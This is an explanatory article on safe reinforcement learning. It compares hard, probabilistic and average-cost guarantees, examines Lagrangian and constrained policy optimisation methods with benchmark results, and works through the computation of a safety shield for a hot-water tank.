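# Whether restricting a learned policy's search space makes it safe

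## Policies, safety properties and kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. On a physical machine, some errors are unacceptable even once, so engineers often restrict the learner by removing certain actions or by letting it search only among controllers of a particular form. Such a restriction can speed up learning by leaving less to search, and it can make the result safe by removing the dangerous options. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) trace the interest in safety back to the 1990s, when researchers wanted to focus learning on relevant or safe regions and to make it converge faster. Speed and safety need separate arguments, because a restriction can provide one without the other.

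### States, actions and policies

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy consumption depends on the water level in a way nobody knows beforehand. The task is to learn to operate the valve so that the heater uses little energy. Every second, the learner observes the state (the water level and the valve's position), picks an action (open or close) and receives a reward, a number that is higher the less energy the heater has used.

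The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If people draw more hot water in the morning, the time of day has to be part of the state. The learner usually does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn about them by acting.

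A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the system has observed. Running a policy produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the learner tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The learner's search space is its policy class, the set of policies that the algorithm may choose from. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot and a small drone. Every policy in the class they use corresponds to a list of real numbers, which training adjusts.

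Every learner, then, already works in a restricted search space, and some restrictions don't lower the best achievable return. In a finite Markov decision process with discounted rewards, an algorithm can search only deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and still find one with the highest possible return. This restriction makes the search much smaller but has no bearing on whether the tank overflows.

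### Never, as against eventually

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as "the tank never overflows". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this precise by treating a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs it permits. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P begins with a finite stretch that no continuation can bring back into P. The tank requirement fits this definition because any overflow happens at a particular second, and nothing the valve does later can undo it.

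"The water eventually reaches 60 litres" is a different kind of requirement, called a liveness property. However long the level has stayed low, it may still rise, so no finite record of the tank can refute the requirement. With a deadline, as in "the water reaches 60 litres within five minutes", it becomes a safety property, because missing the deadline is a final failure. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Proving the safety part usually means finding an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, while proving the liveness part means showing that progress cannot stall for ever.

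The difference matters here because a mechanism that removes actions needs a last moment at which removing one still helps. There is such a moment before a tank overflows, but not when the requirement is only that something eventually happens. Safety alone is also a modest demand, since a valve stuck shut never floods the tank but supplies no hot water. Alshiekh and colleagues rule out that solution with a further safety property, that the tank must never run dry.

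### What a guarantee can claim

Claims called "guarantees" vary widely in strength. Most depend on a model, meaning a description of how the environment responds to actions.

A hard guarantee is a proof that no possible run of the modelled system violates the safety property. For the tank, the level must stay below 100 litres under every pattern of inflow and outflow within the stated ranges, however rare. Krasowski and colleagues describe how such a proof usually goes. For a given state and action, one computes a set that contains every state that could follow, then checks that each state in the set is safe and has a further verified action. By induction, a system that starts in a verified state and takes only verified actions stays safe. The check must never pass a harmful action, though it may reject some harmless ones.

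A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the chance of a violation is at most a stated number. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as safe if its probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most a threshold ν. Mestres and colleagues require the system to stay inside the safe set throughout an episode of fixed length with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of time a guarantee covers matters as much as the probability it states. If a tank has a 1 per cent chance of overflowing in each daily episode, independently of other days, the chance of at least one overflow in a hundred days is about 63 per cent.

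A bound on average cost is weaker still. The designer assigns a cost to undesirable events and requires that the expected total per episode not exceed a limit d. Suppose each second of overflow costs one unit and the limit is one unit per episode. A policy that overflows for 100 seconds in one episode out of a hundred, and never in the rest, meets the limit exactly. Mestres and colleagues point out that, with a suitable cost, the average-cost bound can imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent. A limit on average cost is also not a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because it applies to the average over runs and no single run can violate it.

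The remaining kind of claim comes from tests. If a finished policy completes 300 independent trial episodes without an overflow, one can state with 95 per cent confidence that its chance of overflow per episode is below 1 per cent. This requires no model of the tank, but the trials must resemble the conditions of use.

Phrases such as "safe with high probability" can blur these distinctions. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within a bound throughout learning. The probability concerns whether the learned model of the environment is accurate enough, so a 99 per cent guarantee of this type doesn't mean that 99 runs in 100 are free of violations. Usage of "provably safe" also varies. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term for hard guarantees, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning via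 Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also applies it to probabilistic ones.

### During training and after it

When a policy is trained in a simulator, only the finished policy has to be safe, because mistakes during training, such as overflowing a virtual tank, do no physical damage. If training happens on the real machine, the guarantee has to cover training as well.

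Hard guarantees can cover both training and use if the restriction applies from the first action and stays in place. Alshiekh and colleagues note that when a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, corrects the learner's choices, the learner may finish training with a policy that still picks unsafe actions. Removing the shield then removes the guarantee. A proof about a finished policy covers its use but not its training.

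The point at which a probabilistic guarantee takes effect depends on what the designers know at the start. For example, *RECREG* (2026), a shielding method, has three modes. If the transition probabilities are known, it guarantees safety from the beginning of training. If it has to estimate them from data, the guarantees are statistical. Without an explicit model, it guarantees only convergence, which concerns the final result of learning.

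Vignola and colleagues observe that many average-cost methods ensure safety only at convergence and may violate the constraint before then. Some methods do provide guarantees during training, but each comes with conditions. Vignola and colleagues assume a prior model with a known error bound, and at least one policy that meets the cost limit under every environment compatible with that model. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, bound the expected cost during training by an amount that depends on the accuracy of a learned cost estimate. Mestres and colleagues bound the constraint violation over a run of policy updates, with a confidence that falls in proportion to the number of updates. They acknowledge that their robot experiments did not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

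Test-based bounds hold after training only. They apply to the policy that went through the trials, and further training produces a different policy.

### When a restriction proves safety, and when it saves time

A restriction proves safety if every remaining policy is safe in the model and the model is sound, meaning that it includes every behaviour of the real system that matters for the safety property. Heck and colleagues formalise the first condition as "strong safety", which requires that any policy an agent brings be safe after the shield's corrections. The condition must cover every remaining policy because the learner chooses by reward, and nobody controls which policy it will settle on. Alternatively, one can let the learner finish and then verify only the policy it has chosen. In that case the verification proves safety, and the restriction has at most made the proof easier.

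Soundness is a claim about the world, so it cannot be established by analysis within the model alone. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the model can be much simpler than reality, as long as it errs on the side of including too much. It must cover both the system's randomness and what the designers don't know about the system. For a probabilistic guarantee, it must also have correct probabilities, or at least bounds on them. Where no such model exists, they consider provably safe methods inapplicable. Vignola and colleagues likewise argue that, when learning from experience, no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown environment.

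Restricting the search space makes learning faster if it removes many poor policies and keeps a good one, whether or not the remaining policies are safe.

A small calculation shows how much the two conditions differ. Suppose a tank holds nine litres, starts empty and has no outlet. At each of ten steps, a controller either opens a valve, which adds one litre, or keeps it shut. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible action sequences, each of which amounts to a very simple policy that ignores its observations. Exactly one of them, which opens the valve at every step, overflows the tank.

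Suppose someone keeps 16 of these sequences, picked arbitrarily, and discards the rest. The search is now 64 times smaller, but that doesn't show it is safe. The overflowing sequence may be among the 16 (the chance is 1 in 64 if the pick was random). If it is, and the reward rises with the amount of water taken in, a thorough learner will choose it. Checking all 16 in the model would show whether any of them overflows. This takes little computation with so few sequences, but it is a separate step from restricting the search.

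Suppose instead that someone removes only the overflowing sequence. The remaining 1,023 are all safe in the model, so the learner may pick any of them, but the search is barely shorter. A learner that tries sequences in random order until it finds one particular good one needs 512.5 attempts on average with the full set and 512 with the reduced set. With the arbitrary 16, it would need 8.5 if the good sequence were among them, but the chance of that is 1 in 64 if the 16 are picked at random.

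A restriction can also both shrink the search space and guarantee safety. If the valve has to stay shut for the first six steps, 16 sequences remain, and none of them can put more than four litres into the tank, so the safety proof takes one line. The restriction reduces performance, since the tank could safely have taken nine litres. The proof also holds only if the model is accurate. If the real valve adds three litres at each opening instead of one, four openings add twelve, and the tank can overflow under a policy that was proved safe.

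Existing restrictions apply at different points. A limit on average cost applies to a whole policy. A shield restricts single actions, and a safety filter similarly restricts continuous commands such as a motor's torque. A structured class of controllers fixes the form a policy can take. A planner gives the learner a list of options to choose from. For software agents built on language models, the restriction is often on the tools and data they can access.

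## Constraints on average cost

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) covers controllers that have several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and optimise one while keeping the others within limits. For safety, the limit applies to the expected cost of undesirable events. The task is to find a policy π that maximises the expected discounted reward J(π) while keeping the expected discounted cost J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the limit. A Markov decision process with such limits is called a constrained Markov decision process, and the policies that meet the limits are called feasible policies.

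Suppose a warehouse robot can drive fast or slowly. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 per episode and causes three crashes in every hundred episodes, while driving slowly earns 4 and never causes a crash. Each crash has a cost of 1, the limit on expected cost is 0.01 per episode, and there is no discounting. Always driving fast would exceed the limit. The robot could meet it by always driving slowly, but it earns more if it chooses at random before each episode and drives fast one time in three, which gives an expected cost of exactly 0.01 and an expected reward of 6. Under an average limit, then, the best policy may have to be random, and it may crash as often as the limit allows.

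*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that linear programming finds the best feasible policy if there are finitely many states and actions and the designers know the transition probabilities. Without those probabilities, the learner doesn't know in advance which policies are feasible, meaning which ones meet the cost limit. It has to estimate each candidate's cost from experience, and the estimate may be wrong.

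### The Lagrangian method

Lagrangian methods replace the limit with a penalty. The learner maximises J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels out. Training alternates between updating the policy to improve this score with λ fixed and updating λ itself. To update λ, the learner estimates the policy's cost and replaces λ with max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)), where the learning rate α sets how fast λ changes. The multiplier therefore rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls toward zero while the cost is below it.

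In the warehouse, fast driving scores 10 − 0.03λ and slow driving scores 4, leaving aside the term λd that both share. The scores are equal at λ = 200. If λ starts at 0 and α is 1,000, each update with fast driving raises λ by 20. λ reaches 200 after ten updates, during which the robot crashes at three times the permitted rate. Above 200, slow driving scores higher, so λ falls by 10 per update until fast driving scores higher again. λ then oscillates around 200, and the robot drives fast about a third of the time. Its average crash rate over many updates approaches 0.01, although neither policy has that rate.

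Neural networks change more gradually than this, but *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the same oscillation and overshoot and identifies them as a cause of violations during training. The multiplier responds late because it accumulates past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues add a term for the size of the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, which damps the oscillation.

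Achiam and colleagues also observed violations before convergence. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe zone. Its cost stayed near the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward.

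Even the long-run result depends on assumptions. The analysis in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) requires that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit, and that policy updates come within a bounded error of the best response to the current multipliers. The second condition usually cannot be proved for neural network training.

The estimates are also unreliable when costs are rare. If the robot always drives fast, a batch of 20 episodes contains no crash 54 per cent of the time. The multiplier then falls, even though the true crash rate is three times the limit. Occasional large increases offset these falls on average, but the multiplier becomes very noisy.

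### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep the cost near the limit at every update. The algorithm runs the current policy to estimate its cost and the cost advantage of each action, which is the additional discounted cost of taking that action once instead of following the policy. It uses these estimates to predict the cost of nearby policies. It then picks the policy with the best predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit and whose choices differ little from the current policy's. A step size δ caps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

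The prediction contains an error because it relies on the states that the old policy visits, while the new policy may visit others. Achiam and colleagues prove that, if the new policy solves this optimisation problem exactly, its expected discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The excess does not accumulate across updates, because the bound always starts from d.

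For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the square root is about 0.141. Multiplying by 0.99 and 0.1 gives 0.0140, and dividing by 0.01² gives an excess of about 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is true but uninformative. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 with the same γ and ε would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. With γ = 0.9 and the original δ, the excess is only 1.3 against a maximum cost of 10, so the bound is informative when the horizon is short. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) makes the same criticism of the related bounds on reward, which degenerate as γ approaches 1, and derives replacements that do not.

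Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would satisfy the constraint exactly, provided the first policy does, but they expect its steps to be too small for practical use. The algorithm they run instead approximates the optimisation problem and estimates its terms from samples. It sometimes produces a policy that exceeds the limit, in which case the next update aims only to reduce the cost. For extra margin, they add to the cost a learned prediction of how likely the robot is to enter an unsafe state soon.

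In the simulations, CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task, more consistently than the Lagrangian method did. These results are the main evidence for CPO at γ = 0.99, because the theorem cannot explain them.

### What a limit on the average permits

With a cost of 1 per crash and an average limit of 0.01 per episode, a policy may crash once every hundred episodes on average. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each completing ten episodes a day, could have 100 crashes a day and still comply. A hard guarantee would rule out all crashes within the model.

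Assigning a higher cost to serious accidents helps only partly. If a minor crash costs 1 and a severe crash costs 100, an average limit of 0.01 per episode still permits one severe crash in every 10,000 episodes, and treats it as equivalent to a hundred minor ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise expected-cost limits for this reason and argue that they can lead to riskier behaviour.

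Discounting can loosen the limit much further. At γ = 0.99, a crash at step 460 contributes 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or just under 0.01, to the discounted cost. A policy that crashes in every episode, but never before step 460, satisfies a discounted limit of 0.01.

A policy can also meet an average limit while far exceeding it from some starting positions. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to balance a double pendulum whose motion has no randomness. Under an average limit, both CPO and a Lagrangian method learned policies that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Costs from some positions were far above the limit, even though the average was acceptable.

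### Measured costs

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for measuring progress. In *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on eight simulated tasks, each with three difficulty levels and a cost limit of 25 per episode. They trained each method ten times per task and level, for 500 million steps each time, and tested the final policies on 128 episodes.

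The baseline in the comparison is PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that ignores costs. PPOCost subtracts the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward. PPOLag is the Lagrangian method, and PPOPID uses the multiplier update of Stooke and colleagues. P3O increases a penalty while the policy violates the limit. FOCOPS keeps each new policy close to the last, as CPO does, and CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing cost. PPOSauté is a version of the method of Sootla and colleagues. The comparison did not include CPO.

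The table gives the average cost per episode in three tasks at the easiest level. In Point Goal, a simple robot must reach targets without entering hazards. In Point Push, it must push a block to a target. In Humanoid Velocity, a two-legged robot must stay below a speed limit. The last column covers all 24 combinations of task and level.

| Method | Point Goal | Point Push | Humanoid Velocity | Combinations with average cost below 25 |
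|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.4 | 227.7 | 1,153.0 | 12% |
| PPOCost | 10.2 | 150.8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| PPOLag | 24.9 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 96% |
| PPOPID | 24.9 | 19.9 | 14.3 | 79% |
| FOCOPS | 25.1 | 24.4 | 3.1 | 83% |
| P3O | 25.2 | 26.7 | 19.3 | 71% |
| CRPO | 24.8 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 58% |
| PPOSauté | 94.0 | 244.3 | 480.5 | 25% |

Most of the constrained methods work as intended. They greatly reduce the cost, and many of those that exceed the limit do so by less than two units. In Point Goal, six of them match or nearly match PPO's reward of 36.6, counting PPOCost's 27.1 as near, at a quarter of PPO's cost or less. Several average costs are almost exactly at the limit, as one would expect when taking more risk earns more reward.

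Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25. A policy could average 24.9 with a cost of zero in half its episodes and about 50 in the other half. A low cost can also mean that the robot has learned very little. At the hardest level of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk without using four of its feet, PPOLag, PPOPID, FOCOPS and CRPO all met the limit with a reward of 0.0.

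The final figures also leave out what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods at the easiest level. In Humanoid Velocity, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all finished within the limit but exceeded it earlier in training. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself.

Rankings differ between benchmarks. PPOPID was the most reliable method in *HASARD* (2025), a set of tasks in a first-person video game, while *SteinGate* (2026) reports Lagrangian baselines that stayed above the limit. Small limits seem particularly difficult. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a shield with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, using a limit of 0.5 because the two algorithms seemed to struggle with lower ones. That limit is fifty times looser than one crash per hundred episodes. Even so, PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge within a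 million steps in all six environments, and CPO failed to in four, though these results come from only three runs per environment.

### Requiring the limit on almost every run

To address the weakness of averages, Sootla and colleagues require each run to stay within the limit with probability one. Their method adds the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at d and shrinks with every cost, so the policy can become more cautious as less of the budget remains. Once the budget is negative, a penalty replaces the ordinary reward. Any standard learning algorithm can then train a policy on the enlarged problem.

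This changes the meaning of the warehouse limit. Without discounting, a single crash exhausts a budget of 0.01, so the robot may never crash, and only slow driving meets the limit. In a model with finitely many states and actions, the requirement is as strong as a hard guarantee, because any violation possible under the policy occurs within finitely many steps and so has a positive probability.

The proof assumes that costs are bounded, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that the probabilities of the next state vary continuously with the present state and action. It also assumes that the penalty is infinite but that there is an optimal policy whose total penalty is finite. No such policy exists if every policy risks exceeding the budget, for instance because a sensor may break at any time. The learner must also find the optimal policy.

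In practice, Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty, so a large enough reward can again make a small risk worth taking. In their tests, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but penalties of 10,000 or more increased it again, which they attribute to numerical problems.

In tests on swinging up a pendulum, with 100 runs for each trained policy, the method stayed within budget on every run, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it on some. This is an improvement, but 100 runs without a violation show only that a policy's failure rate is below about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few runs exceeded the budget. The method also doesn't address violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), adjusts the budget as training proceeds to reduce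 them.

PPOSauté may have done poorly in the comparison by Tomilin and colleagues partly because they discounted the budget at 0.99 per step, which makes any unspent budget grow. Sootla and colleagues did not discount it in their experiments. When Tomilin and colleagues changed the discount factor to 0.999, the cost in Point Goal fell from 93.6 to 0.2, but the reward also fell, from 34.6 to −0.6.

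Another way to tighten an average limit is to constrain each state separately. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each state then needs its own multiplier, so a second neural network has to approximate the multipliers, and the usual update oscillates severely. The paper proposes a more stable update and proves that the multipliers converge, but this proof again concerns the end of training.

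Learning a probability-one limit from samples requires some assumption about rare events. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes work by Castellano and colleagues on finding the smallest budget that a task permits. Their guarantee on the number of samples assumes that the learner can query a simulator and that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. Without that minimum, a crash that happens once in a billion steps could go unseen in any realistic amount of data.

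## How a shield is computed and what it proves

Engineers compute a shield before learning starts, so the learner doesn't have to flood anything to find out what causes a flood.

The idea comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes how to enforce a few critical properties on designs too complex to verify. One example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may depend on car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, but only three rules are critical: the two roads must never have green lights together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield is a small circuit between the controller and the lights that changes the controller's output only when that output would break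 a rule. Engineers then have to certify only the shield for these rules, not the controller.

The traffic rules concern the lights, which the shield sets directly, but a tank's valve affects the water level only gradually. If the level could jump from 50 litres to 100 in one second, no rule for the valve could prevent an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add a coarse model of the environment that specifies what can happen next.

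### From a requirement to a game

With the inflow and outflow given earlier, the level of the hot-water tank rises by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second while it is shut. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

Alshiekh and colleagues write the requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for properties of sequences of events. In this notation, G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The level limits are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The holding rule for shutting the valve is

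G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open at one step and shut at the next, it must stay shut for two more steps. A second formula requires the valve to stay open for two more steps after it opens.

A standard algorithm translates such a safety property into an automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as events occur. The tank's automaton has six ordinary states, which record whether the valve is open or shut and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. Any violation leads to an error state.

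The model is a second automaton, with one state for each whole litre from 0 to 99. "Level 93" means at least 93 litres but less than 94. An open valve can leave the level unchanged or raise it by one or two, and a shut valve can leave it unchanged or lower it by one. The model contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater, whose energy consumption doesn't affect whether the tank overflows. If the real tank does something the model rules out, the model moves to a special state that Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state.

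Running the two automata side by side gives 6 × 100 = 600 combined states, plus the error state and the paradise state. These 602 states are the positions in a game between a controller and the environment. In each round, the controller chooses a valve setting, and the environment then chooses any next level that the model allows. (In the formal definition, the environment moves first by revealing the current level. Counting that level as part of the state gives the order used here.) The environment wins if the game ever reaches the error state, and the controller wins otherwise. A game with this rule is called a safety game. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every possible pattern of inflow and outflow. The paradise state counts as a win for the controller because the controller only has to be correct in environments that fit the model.

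### Computing the winning region

The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does. The following loop computes it by working backwards from the violations:

1. Let W be the set of all states that do not already violate the requirement.
2. For each state in W, look for an action after which every possible next state is also in W. Mark the state if no such action exists.
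3. Remove the marked states from W. If there were any, return to step 2. Otherwise stop, because W is now the winning region.

In symbols, let Post(g, a) be the set of states that can follow action a in state g. The loop starts with W₀, the set of safe states, and computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : Post(g, a) ⊆ Wᵢ for some action a}

until two successive sets are equal.

The loop must end, since there are finitely many states and every pass except the last removes at least one. If pass i removes a state, the environment can force a violation from that state within i steps. From each state that remains, some action leads only to states that also remain, so the controller can continue safely for ever. In state g, the shield permits exactly the actions a for which Post(g, a) lies inside W.

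A program can save time by re-examining only the states that lead directly to a removed one, rather than every state in every pass. The running time then grows in proportion to the number of states plus the number of transitions, the bound that Bloem and colleagues use.

### The water tank in full

Step 1 leaves levels 1 to 99 in all six valve states, or 594 states. Level 0 counts as dry.

The first pass removes states in which the valve is locked and a violation may occur in the next second. A valve that has been open for only one or two seconds has to stay open, and the level may rise by 2, so the pass removes levels 98 and 99 for both durations. It also removes level 1 when the valve has been shut for only one or two seconds, because the valve then has to stay shut. The second pass removes three more states, which can lead to the removed levels while the valve is still locked. Levels 96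 and 97 can lead to 98 or 99 when the valve has been open for one second, and level 2 can lead to level 1 when it has been shut for one second. The third pass removes nothing, so 585 states form the winning region.

| Valve | Levels in the winning region | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Shut for 3 seconds or more | 1–99 | Level 1: open only. Levels 2–93: either setting. Levels 94–99: stay shut only |
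| Open for 1 second | 1–95 | Stay open |
| Open for 2 seconds | 1–97 | Stay open |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1–99 | Levels 1–3: stay open only. Levels 4–97: either setting. Levels 98–99: shut only |
| Shut for 1 second | 3–99 | Stay shut |
| Shut for 2 seconds | 2–99 | Stay shut |

The upper threshold follows from the holding rule. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres. The tank reaches level 99 at most if the valve opens at level 93, but it can reach 100 and overflow if the valve opens at 94. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above level 93.

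The lower threshold determines when the valve may shut. Once shut, the valve has to stay shut for three seconds, during which 3 litres can drain away. At least 1 litre remains if the valve shuts at level 4, but the tank can run dry if it shuts at level 3, so an open valve has to stay open below level 4. A valve that has already been shut for three seconds can stay shut until the level falls to 1, because it can open at any moment and the level cannot fall once it does. At level 1 it has to open.

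A check that looked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at level 97, because the level can't exceed 99 a second later. But the valve would then have to stay open for two more seconds, letting in up to 4 more litres.

The shield is slightly too strict because the model is coarse. Shutting the valve at 3.5 litres would be harmless, since at least half a litre would remain after three seconds, but the shield forbids it because the model does not distinguish 3.5 litres from 3.0.

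This shield barely reduces the search space. With levels 1 to 99 and the holding rule in force, a deterministic policy that observes the level in whole litres and how long the valve has kept its setting has a choice in 198 situations, 99 with the valve shut and 99 with it open. There are therefore 2¹⁹⁸ such policies. The shield dictates the setting in 12 of these situations, which leaves 2¹⁸⁶ policies, or about 10⁵⁶, all of them safe in the model.

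The shield can leave the learner far less freedom when the margins are tight. With the same valve and a capacity of 8 litres, the learner has a choice only when the valve is open and the level is 4 or 5. With a capacity of 7 litres, opening the valve even at level 1 could cause an overflow, so the loop removes every state and no shield exists.

### Before or after the learner's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield to a learner. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to pick from. A post-posed shield lets the learner pick any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The learner can also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. It substitutes an action of its own only if all the ranked actions are unsafe.

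Post-posed shielding also works with a trained policy and requires no changes to the learning algorithm. But when the shield replaces an action during training, someone has to decide what reward the learner should record for the original action.

One option is to credit the learner's original choice with the reward that followed the replacement. Suppose the tank is at level 95, the learner chooses to open the valve and the shield keeps it shut. If the heater then uses little energy, the choice to open gets the credit. The learner may come to prefer that choice at level 95, since it never led to harm. If someone removes the shield after training, that choice opens the valve, and the tank can overflow within three seconds.

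The other option is to record a penalty for the rejected action, which teaches the learner to avoid it. But the learner may have visited some dangerous states too rarely to learn about them, so the shield has to stay on after training with either option. A preemptive shield also has to stay on, because a policy that has only chosen from a list of safe actions has learned nothing about the others.

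### Correctness, minimum interference and convergence

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. The first is correctness, which means that every run the learner, the shield and the environment can produce together meets the requirement, and that the shield always leaves the learner at least one action. The proof is the induction described earlier, with the winning region as the set of verified states. A run can reach the error state only after the environment does something that contradicts the model. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses, so it applies to both an untrained neural network and a policy designed to cause a flood.

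The second property, minimum interference, rules out a shield that always keeps the valve in one safe pattern, which would also be correct but would leave nothing to learn. If the shield blocks an action, then in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, taking that action creates a positive probability of a violation, whatever the learner does afterwards. To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment in which everything the model allows has a positive probability. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could win the game after it. A violation takes finitely many steps, each with a positive probability in the constructed environment, so the violation also has a positive probability.

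Therefore, no correct shield for this model can be more permissive, meaning allow more actions. A more permissive shield may well exist for a particular tank. If the household always draws at least half a litre per second, opening the valve at level 94 is harmless, but a shield computed from a model that allows zero outflow must still block it.

Any learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with a shield, because the shielded problem is itself a Markov decision process. Its states combine the environment's state with the shield's state, and the actions available in each state exclude those the shield blocks. The algorithm converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield.

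This argument requires the learner to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. At level 50, for instance, the available actions depend on how long the valve has kept its setting, so the learner needs to know more than the level. With a post-posed shield, the rule for choosing replacement actions must also stay the same over time, although it may involve chance. If the rule changed during training, so would the decision process the learner faces. The argument does not supply a convergence proof for learning algorithms that lack one, which include most methods that use neural networks.

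### What the proof assumes

The model must be sound. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at level 93 can add 9 litres, and the tank can overflow even with the shield running.

If an observation contradicts the model, the game moves to the paradise state, from which every action counts as winning. A shield built exactly to the definition would then permit every action from that point on. A single unexpected reading, even from a brief sensor fault, would end the overflow guarantee, so a practical system needs an alarm or a fallback.

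Including faults in the model can make a hard guarantee impossible. If the valve may jam open permanently, the winning region is empty, because the controller must eventually open the valve to stop the tank running dry, and the environment can jam it when it does. This is one reason some shields accept a small probability of failure.

The proof also assumes that sensor readings are accurate. If the gauge reads 2 litres too low, it shows 93 when the true level is 95, so the shield permits opening and the level can reach 101. Engineers who know that the gauge may be off by 2 litres can block the valve from opening above a reading of 91. This again makes the shield stricter than necessary most of the time.

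Finally, the system must start inside the winning region. If the shield takes over at level 97 with a valve that opened one second ago, the valve must stay open for two more seconds, so no permitted action rules out an overflow.

### How the game grows

The number of game states is the number of states in the requirement's automaton multiplied by the number in the model. If the tank's valve had to keep each setting for ten seconds instead of three, the automaton would need 20 states instead of 6, and the game would have about 2,000 states. Measuring the level in tenths of a litre would multiply the original number of game states by ten, to about 6,000.

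The number of states multiplies with each interacting part. If one tank has 600 states, two tanks that share a supply pipe have 600 × 600 = 360,000 combined states, and five have about 78 trillion. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the game is of little use at that scale. If the tanks do not affect each other, each can have its own small shield.

Computation time grows faster still in the original hardware method, by Bloem and colleagues. After the controller makes an error, their shield tracks every state the controller might have been meant to reach, so that it can return control as soon as possible. The method therefore works with sets of automaton states, and its time bound is exponential in the size of the automaton. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid tracking these sets by continuing from the action that the shield executed.

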